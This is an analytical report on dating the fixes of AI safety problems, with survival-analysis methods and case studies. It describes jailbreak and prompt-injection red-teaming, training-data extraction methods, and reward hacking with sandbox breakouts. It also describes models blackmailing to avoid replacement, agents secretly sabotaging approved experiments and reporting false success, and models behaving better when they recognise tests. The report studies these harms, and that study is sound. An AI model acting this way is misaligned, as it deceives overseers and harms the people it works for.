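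| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Checks answers together with requests | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

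Anthropic ran the final version of the classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and they flagged only 0.05% of requests. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The end date for a fix would be the day the classifiers started blocking requests.

The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody got all eight answers at the required level of detail. But the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in an area. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on more than five of the eight, so it may meet that definition.

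One vulnerability is also too few to show much improvement. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none if vulnerabilities arise independently. The decline over the four versions suggests progress, but the questions and payments also changed.

The testers were outsiders, but Anthropic ran the programme and set the scoring. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks in the second-to-last version. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's record of getting through every system it has tested.

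A coder could create an entry for "universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction in one developer's hosted models" and mark it no higher than provisional until independent testers have tested the final version for a year. The entry for jailbreaks in general would stay open, because the classifiers don't cover most harmful requests and don't protect other companies' models.

### Adoption can take much longer than a fix

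SQL injection has a complete remedy, but attacks peaked more than ten years after people first described them, so the date of a fix and the date of its adoption need separate columns. According to David C, the attacks are now rare on websites. Measuring until they became rare would give a lag of well over ten years, most of which had nothing to do with inventing a remedy.

The number of attacks is a poor guide to whether a fix exists, because it also depends on how many systems are vulnerable. With SQL injection, the number of websites with databases was growing. Attacks on AI agents could also become more common as more agents are deployed, even while the defences improve. David C warns that prompt injection may follow the same pattern if developers add language models to most applications without designing for the risk.

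Adoption may be faster for some AI products. OpenAI could replace the model for every Atlas user at once, because the model runs on the company's own systems. People who run a downloaded model themselves may keep using the old version for years, and the developer has no way to update it. An adoption date should therefore specify the share of users it refers to, such as 90%, and the products covered.

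### Partial fixes, workarounds and problems that return

| What happened | Code | End date |
|---|---|---|
| A released product meets the whole rule | Fixed | Release date |
| It meets everything except the 12-month period | Provisional | Release date, in the second estimate only |
| The remedy helps but misses the threshold | Open, partly reduced | None |
| The developer removes the feature or tells users to be careful | Open, worked around | None |
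| The problem returns within 12 months | Open | Delete the earlier end date |
| The problem returns after 12 months | Fixed, with a new linked entry | Keep the first end date |
| The type of system goes out of use | Retired | Date of retirement, which is not a fix date |

For a partial fix, the coder should record the size of the reduction and the date, so that readers can see how the estimate would change with a looser threshold. Almost any partial fix can be made to look complete by redefining the problem as whatever the fix solved, so the coder should split an entry only along lines that would have made sense before the fix existed. The line between narrow and general-purpose agents is acceptable because it depends on what the product is for.

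Workarounds move the burden to the user. Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's passwords, and a "Watch mode", in which the user has to confirm sensitive actions. OpenAI also advises users to give the agent specific instructions. These measures may prevent harm, but in logged out mode the agent cannot do tasks that need an account, and advice leaves the product as vulnerable as before. If the developer makes a restriction the default and the product stays within the cost limit, the coder can treat it as a mitigation and test it like any other.

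Problems can return when developers replace their models. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 41.9% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was also better at ordinary tasks. Neither model counted as fixed, but the comparison shows that a newer model can be much more vulnerable than the one before it. If a developer switches off a defence because it costs too much, the coder should also treat that as a return of the problem.

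If a problem returns more than a year after its fix, the new entry starts when someone first demonstrates the problem publicly on the newer model. It needs a link to the old entry because the two cases are not independent. If most of the "fixed" problems on a list have linked entries like this, the recorded fix times are probably too short.

Some problems go away without being fixed because people stop using the kind of system that had them. Suppose a weakness affects only chatbots that store all their users' conversations in one shared file, and developers abandon that design because it is slow. Counting this as a fix would make safety work look faster than it was, but leaving it open would keep a problem on the list that nobody will ever work on. Statisticians call this a competing outcome, and it needs its own code in the data for estimates to handle it correctly.

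A coder should use the "retired" code only when the whole type of system has gone out of use and its replacements don't have the weakness. If the replacements do have it, the problem is still open and keeps its original start date. For example, Claude 3 Haiku went out of service before Nguyen and colleagues could finish testing it, but prompt injection remains a problem for the Claude models that replaced it.

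## Start and end dates for eleven AI safety problems

Each of the eleven problems in the table has one start date and two possible end dates. The lenient end date is the day a developer first shipped a remedy, however well it worked. The strict end date is the day a developer released a remedy that later held up when outsiders tested it, including attackers who knew about it. Only a remedy that meets the strict standard comes close to a deployable mitigation, but people often mean the lenient one when they call a problem fixed. The observation period ends on 12 November 2026.

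| Problem | Start | First remedy shipped (lenient end) | Remedy that held up in outside tests (strict end) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | December 2013 | None known | None | Open |
| Racist photo labels | 28 June 2015 | By 1 July 2015 | None for the general weakness | Worked around; last public check May 2023 |
| Reward hacking | December 2016 | 22 May 2025 | None | Open, partly reduced |
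| Toxic continuations | September 2020 | 27 January 2022 | None under attack | Partly reduced; no recent figure |
| Verbatim leakage | December 2020 | By October 2022 | None | Open |
| Prompt injection | 11 September 2022 | 18 July 2024 | None | Open, partly reduced |
| Jailbreaks | 2 December 2022 | 22 May 2025, weapons requests only | None | Open, partly reduced |
| Sycophancy | December 2022 | 7 August 2025 | None | Open, partly reduced |
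| Glitch tokens | 5 February 2023 | 14 February 2023 | None for the class | Patched in one product; no recent figure |
| Emergent misalignment | 24 February 2025 | November 2025 | None | Open, partly reduced |
| Blackmail in staged tests | 22 May 2025 | 15 October 2025 | None; models recognise the tests | No blackmail in one developer's tests |

When several releases could count as the first remedy, the table uses the earliest one backed by a dated public claim. If an earlier remedy was never announced, the actual lag is shorter than the table shows.

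These eleven cases were hand-picked to illustrate the method, so they can't be used to estimate how long AI safety problems typically take to fix. All of them became well known, and eight of the ten lenient dates come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have published a lot about their own models' faults.

### Adversarial images

The first remedy for adversarial images came a year after the December 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on both clean and altered pictures. Its error rate on altered pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the attack took only one step.

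In November 2015 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on the first one's confidence scores instead of on plain labels. In their tests it cut the attackers' success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Nine months later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published attacks that succeeded against it every time. Using the distillation paper as the end date would give a fix time of 23 months for a problem that is still open.

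In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that attackers follow, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

Adversarial training withstood these attacks, but it has improved slowly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier that correctly labeled 45.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker could shift each pixel by 8 steps out of 255. The best classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison correctly labeled 75.28% at the same limit. The true gain is probably larger, because attacks have become stronger since 2017. No developer appears to have announced a product with this protection, so the row has no lenient end date either.

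### Racist photo labels

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, posted on Twitter that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". A Google engineer replied within hours. By 1 July, when the BBC reported the company's apology, Google had stopped the app from using the label.

In January 2018 WIRED searched a large collection of animal pictures in Google Photos for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys and got no results. Google confirmed that it had blocked the terms. It had not restored the label by May 2023, when The New York Times repeated the check and the app still could not find a gorilla. Google told the newspaper that the label's benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

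This is arguably a fix, because the restriction is on by default, users lose only a few animal names, and the original insult cannot recur in that app. Three days is a fair fix time for an entry called "Google Photos calls people gorillas".

The table uses the general weakness, that image classifiers give Black people demeaning labels, because that entry would have made sense before anyone knew what Google would do. Deleting one word does not change the classifier. In September 2021 Facebook apologised after its software asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more videos about primates.

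### Glitch tokens

A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, drawn from a fixed list. On 5 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins published *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a LessWrong post about tokens that made OpenAI's GPT-3 behave strangely. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other tokens produced evasions or insults.

SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a user on Reddit, a discussion site. The name was common in the text OpenAI used to build its token list, but apparently almost absent from the text it used to train the model. The problem arose because the model had a token for the name but had been trained on almost no examples of it.

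According to a 14 February update to the post, ChatGPT appeared to be patched, but the older models OpenAI offered to programmers still misbehaved. This gives a fix time of nine days for ChatGPT.

Developers can easily repeat this mistake when they build a new token list, because the list may not match the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automatic method for finding such tokens and reports them in many models from different developers. Developers can now easily check for the problem before release, but there is no public record of how many do.

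### Toxic continuations

Early language models only continued the text they were given, sometimes with abuse. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested several models on about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and found that even harmless openings could lead to toxic text. The researchers tried remedies such as banning rude words and retraining on cleaner data, but none prevented toxic text entirely.

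The first widely used remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. On 27 January 2022, 16 months after the *RealToxicityPrompts* paper, OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying developers. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that these models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request they were no better than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

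Outside tests showed the same split on later models. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much less toxic than GPT-3 in ordinary use, but both produced toxic text almost every time when given instructions designed to break their safeguards.

Whether this row has a strict end date depends on whether the test should include an attacker. The problem as defined in 2020 had no attacker, since the openings were ordinary sentences. Under that definition, someone could date the end to 2023 by setting a loose enough threshold. The table requires an attack test for every row, so the part of this problem that remains is jailbreaking.

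There is little recent evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers pre-release tests in more than 200 pages. It has headings for harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias, but none for toxic continuations. Testers may have dropped toxic continuations because models rarely produce them any more.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), simulated users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question. The largest model agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Training on human feedback did not remove the sycophancy.

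A likely reason for sycophancy is that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). The remedy for toxic text may therefore have made sycophancy worse.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

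The rollback took days and worked, but it only returned users to an older model with the usual amount of sycophancy, so it counts as fixing one instance of the problem. The first release with a published reduction in sycophancy was GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, 32 months after the first paper. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them.

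In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. Both companies tested their own models. A strict end date would require an outside test that also penalises needless disagreement, since a model could otherwise pass by contradicting everyone.

### Verbatim leakage of training data

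Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 suspicious passages. They confirmed that 604 were copies from the training data, some of which contained people's names and contact details.

One early remedy was to delete repeated passages before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that this made models emit memorised text ten times less often. Another was to filter the output. GitHub had added an optional filter to Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, by October 2022, at most 22 months after the first paper. The filter blocked suggestions that matched public code.

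Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that caught every exact copy, then got round it by asking for the text in a slightly different form, such as capital letters.

Ordinary safety training did not remove the memorised text either. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to write out training data instead. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

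The problem remained in January 2026, when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues published *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a jailbreak, and almost all of it from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so leakage varies greatly between products. These models all date from 2025, and the same test on models from late 2026 might give lower figures.

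### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking in June 2016, mostly with imagined examples such as a cleaning robot. OpenAI publicly demonstrated it that December in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The company had trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

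The problem began to affect commercial products when companies started rewarding language models in training for passing automated tests on programming tasks. A model can pass by writing code that only works for those tests. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, programmers complained that it did this. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it said were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

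This is the lenient end, almost eight and a half years after the boat. Counted from Sonnet 3.7, the same remedy took three months.

Other models kept cheating. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. That year Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried punishing a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating, but the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

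Cheating rates have fallen since. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that have no honest solution, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

A related test measures whether a model uses passwords or files that it finds outside its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. A model could solve most of the 1,800 tasks only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 broke out in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

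An outside test suggests some caution about the newest figures. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

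The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated least of the models on the whole benchmark, at about 10% on average, against about 30% for the next best. Some of that cheating was lying about what its code did. If a model behaves better when it believes someone is testing it, its score on any test it recognises understates how often it cheats in real use.

### Emergent misalignment

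Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment* on 24 February 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to selected questions were alarming, such as claims that AI should rule over humans. A second model, trained on similar code in conversations where the user asked for flawed code for a security class, showed no such change. The change seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

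Two laboratory remedies followed quickly. In June 2025 Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a small amount of further training on harmless data, in one case 120 examples, reversed the misalignment.

In November MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became willing to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

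Their most effective remedy was inoculation prompting. Arb Research explains the idea as asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not become inclined to misbehave generally. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had started using the method to train Claude, which gives a lenient end date nine months after the first paper.

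No outside test has measured how well the remedy works in a released product. A related but milder problem appeared in 2026. According to Anthropic, some of the tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords, and the cheating spread to other computer tasks that the company had kept out of training. It spread only to similar tasks, which is much less alarming than a model with the goal of ruling over humans. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

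### Blackmail in staged tests

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read in the company's email that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and that the engineer was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June Anthropic published a study, with code, in which many of 16 models from several companies did the same. Requiring published code would move the start date from May to June.

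Later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gave an explanation and a remedy. The company's two main hypotheses were that later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the model had learned it from its initial training text and later training had failed to suppress it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Almost all of its alignment training had consisted of chat conversations without tools, which was enough for chatbots but not for agents.

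Anthropic tried the obvious remedy of training a model on situations very similar to the tests, using only responses in which the model did not misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the same responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, it fell to 3%.

A dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though it looked nothing like the tests. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

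Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released on 15 October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. On the lenient reading, the problem took just under five months to fix.

The strict reading is harder because the run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic chose not to report that model's full results for these scenarios. According to a passage that Willison copied from the system card, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative of a real crisis.

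Anthropic could also have trained the model to pass the test without changing much else. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.5, released two weeks before Haiku 4.5, scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. The broader training was meant to solve this.

Test recognition has since become more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's tools, recognition influenced a decision in 43% of test conversations for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5 in July. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether recognition improves or worsens the model's behavior, or by how much. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trend across the industry and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected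 before release.

New scenarios still produce new failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11, for instance by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. Ten other models hid nothing in 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

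These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures on purpose and adjusted the scenario to particular models. One of these was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. Whether a problem has an end date depends on how broadly its entry is defined. "Claude blackmails people in the 2025 scenario" has a plausible end date, while "agents act against the people they work for" is clearly still open. Anthropic writes that its methods cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

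### Dates for jailbreaks and prompt injection

The start date for jailbreaks is 2 December 2022, when Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected working examples, two days after ChatGPT came out. The lenient end date is 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 Anthropic called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no evidence of one for that model. These are Anthropic's statements about its own products, and they cover only the worst kind of jailbreak.

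The lenient end date for prompt injection is 18 July 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, its first model trained to rank instructions by their source. The problem's status in late 2026 depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks that had worked on other models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% against the best model from another developer.

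Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then tested Fable 5.1 on the same ones, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. An extra safeguard that inspects incoming text reduced this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this attacker as far better placed than real ones, which is fair, because a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the target.

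Remedies can interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the harder test came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter may send away the requests most likely to contain a strong attack.

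### How much the end date matters

The time to fix racist photo labels changed most between the two end dates, from three days to more than 11 years. For glitch tokens, it went from nine days to at least three years and nine months. In both cases, the developer quickly repaired one product, but the general weakness remained elsewhere.

The fix times for blackmail and emergent misalignment also changed a lot, the first from five months to at least 17 and the second from nine months to at least 20. These minimums are short only because the problems are recent. The time for reward hacking changed least in proportion, from about eight and a half years to almost ten, because its first remedy came so late. Adversarial images have neither end date, so the choice between them makes no difference.

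No problem in the table has a strict end date. This is partly because of how the table was made, since it favours famous problems and most entries describe a class of weakness. There are also too few outside tests. For sycophancy and emergent misalignment, nobody seems to have run the test that could establish an end date.

### What the quick fixes had in common

Four rows have a lenient end date within a year of the start: photo labels, glitch tokens, blackmail and emergent misalignment. The clearest thing they share is a remedy that required only a small change. Google gave up a few search terms, OpenAI's researchers needed as few as 120 training examples, and inoculation prompting changes only the instructions used in training. Anthropic's advice dataset contained about 3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text a large model learns from. The remedies that took longer often had larger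 drawbacks. Adversarial training makes classifiers worse at ordinary pictures, and strict limits make agents less useful.

A narrow cause made glitch tokens easier to fix, because a developer can list the faulty entries. This explanation fits the other cases less well. The photo label had a broad cause, and its narrow remedy removed the label but left the weakness. Researchers understood early on that repeated passages, which are easier to memorise, were a main cause of verbatim leakage, but removing the repeats only reduced the leaks.

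Commercial pressure explains some of the fast fixes. Google and OpenAI acted within days when users were publicly angry, and Anthropic reduced reward hacking within three months of releasing a model that annoyed paying programmers. But glitch tokens caused little embarrassment and were fixed almost as quickly as the photo label. Prompt injection is the strongest counterexample, because companies that want to sell agents have a strong reason to fix it and have not managed to in four years.

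Effort is hard to separate from difficulty in any of these cases. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve safeguards step by step with each new model. The blackmail problem fits this description, since each generation of Claude gave Anthropic another chance to change the training. Leike also thinks alignment is still in "easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman, so the same approach may take longer with stronger ones.

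The table cannot show whether developers are getting faster at fixing problems, because of right truncation. Two of the four quickly fixed problems started in 2025, and a problem from that year can't yet have a recorded fix time of more than 22 months.

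## Estimating fix times when many problems are still unsolved

None of the eleven problems has a strict end date, so nobody can average their strict fix times. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends while many of its patients are still alive. Their methods use only the length of time each case was observed and whether the event happened in that time.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve by hand

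In a hypothetical set of ten problems, developers fixed five after 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. The other five are still open after 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 and 10 years. The median fix time of the five fixed problems is 2 years, but that figure leaves out the open problems, which have gone unfixed for a combined 24 years.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses those years. At each age when a fix happened, it counts the fixes, d, and the problems at risk, n, which are the ones that had reached that age without a fix and were still under observation. The share of problems still open after age t is

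S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each fix age up to t.

| Age at fix (years) | At risk | Fixed | Factor | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.37 |

The problem still open at 1.5 years counts as at risk in the first two rows and then drops out. Dropping it doesn't lower the curve, but each later fix is then a larger share of the remaining problems. By convention, an open problem with exactly the same age as a fix counts as at risk for that fix.

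The curve first falls to 50% or below at year 5, so the half-life is 5 years, two and a half times the median of the fixed problems alone. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tested the Kaplan-Meier method on 1,000 simulated cases with a true median of 25 and about three in ten cases censored. They got a median of 25.1 with it and 22.1 when they dropped the censored cases.

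### A single rate, and why ten problems say so little

A simpler estimate assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an open problem is equally likely to get a fix at any age. The estimate of the hazard is the number of fixes divided by the total time all the problems spent at risk. The fixed problems contribute 11.5 years and the open ones 24:

5 / 35.5 = 0.141 fixes per year at risk

The half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by this rate, or 4.9 years. That is close to the Kaplan-Meier figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because there were only five fixes.

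Five fixes are consistent with a wide range of rates. If the expected number of fixes in 35.5 years were 11.7, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing five or fewer, and if it were 1.6, there would be the same chance of seeing five or more. These limits correspond to rates of 0.329 and 0.046 fixes a year, so the 95% interval for the half-life runs from about 2.1 to 15.2 years.

The width of this interval depends on the number of fixes. With 20 fixes, the upper end would be about 2.5 times the lower end, compared with about seven times here. Adding a hundred problems documented last month would barely narrow the interval, since few of them would have a fix yet.

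The curve is even less certain, because it doesn't assume a constant hazard. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to measure its uncertainty, adds up d / (n × (n − d)) over the fix ages. By year 5 the sum is 0.27, and 0.17 of that comes from the last fix, when only three problems were at risk. The resulting 95% interval for the share still open after five years runs from 6% to 69%. Since the interval's upper end never drops below 50%, the curve gives no upper limit on the half-life. Bergal similarly warns that the last hundred years of the curve for mathematical conjectures contain few data points.

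### Problems that joined the list late

Suppose the problem that is open at 10 years was added to the list only in year 6, when it appeared in a research agenda. If a developer had fixed it in year 4, it would never have been on the agenda. No fix in its first six years could have been recorded, so counting those years as time at risk makes problems seem to last longer than they do.

The remedy is to count the problem as at risk only from the age at which it joined.

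| Age at fix (years) | At risk, uncorrected | At risk, corrected | Share still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |

The median falls from 5 years to 3 because one problem had a wrong entry date. The constant-hazard estimate of the half-life changes less, from 4.9 years to 4.1, as the total time at risk drops from 35.5 years to 29.5.

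Medical researchers know this error well. One study found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. A later analysis of the same data found no significant difference after accounting for the fact that actors have to live long enough to win. Cancer studies can make the same error when they include people diagnosed before the study began, and *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* recommends the same correction. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues with a true median of 25, ignoring late entry gave an estimate of 31.3, and correcting for it gave 24.4.

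The correction can be unreliable at the youngest ages if most problems joined the list when they were several years old, because very few are at risk at those ages. If only one problem is at risk at six months and a developer fixes it, the curve drops to zero and stays there. In such cases, it is better to start the curve at an age when enough problems are at risk, for example by estimating what share of the problems open at two years are still open at five.

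Another option is to measure each problem's time from the day it joined the list. This avoids late entry, but it estimates how much longer problems last once listed, rather than their total fix time. Either way, the list needs a column for the date each problem joined.

### Fixes dated only to a range

A coder may know only that a product failed an outside test in one year and passed in another, not when the fix happened. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) describe the same issue in cancer trials, where doctors check patients for progression at scheduled visits. If researchers use the visit dates as the dates of progression, the survival curve drops at each visit and stays flat in between, and readers may think a flat stretch means no more events are coming.

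Some versions of the Kaplan-Meier estimator accept a range instead of a date. For a short list, it is easier to run the ordinary estimator twice, once with the earliest possible date and once with the latest. If the fix at 3 years in the invented list could have happened between 2.2 and 4.5 years, the median is 5 years with either date. With the early date, 57% of problems are still open at year 3 and the constant-hazard half-life is 4.8 years. With the late date, the figures are 69% and 5.1 years. The uncertainty about this date matters much less than the small number of fixes.

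### Problems that end without a fix

Right-censoring assumes that a fix could still come. That is false for a problem with a competing outcome, such as retirement.

Suppose the invented problems at 1.5 and 4 years had been retired at those ages instead of still being open. The correct calculation is then to multiply d/n at each fix age by the share of problems that were still neither fixed nor retired just before that age. The sum of these products up to a given age is the chance that a problem has been fixed by then.

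| Age (years) | Event | At risk | Fixed so far | Retired so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fix | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Fix | 9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | Retirement | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Fix | 7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Fix | 5 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4 | Retirement | 4 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Fix | 3 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

By year 5, developers have fixed 54% of the problems. Treating the two retired problems as open would raise that figure to 63%. The error can be much larger. Among bone marrow transplant patients in an example that Alligon and colleagues cite, treating death as censoring gave a 52% chance of relapse within five years, while the correct figure was 32%.

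The rate is still 0.141 fixes a year, because the time at risk is the same, but it now implies a different long-run outcome. With five fixes and two retirements in 35.5 years at risk, about five in seven problems would eventually be fixed if both rates stayed constant, and the rest would be retired first.

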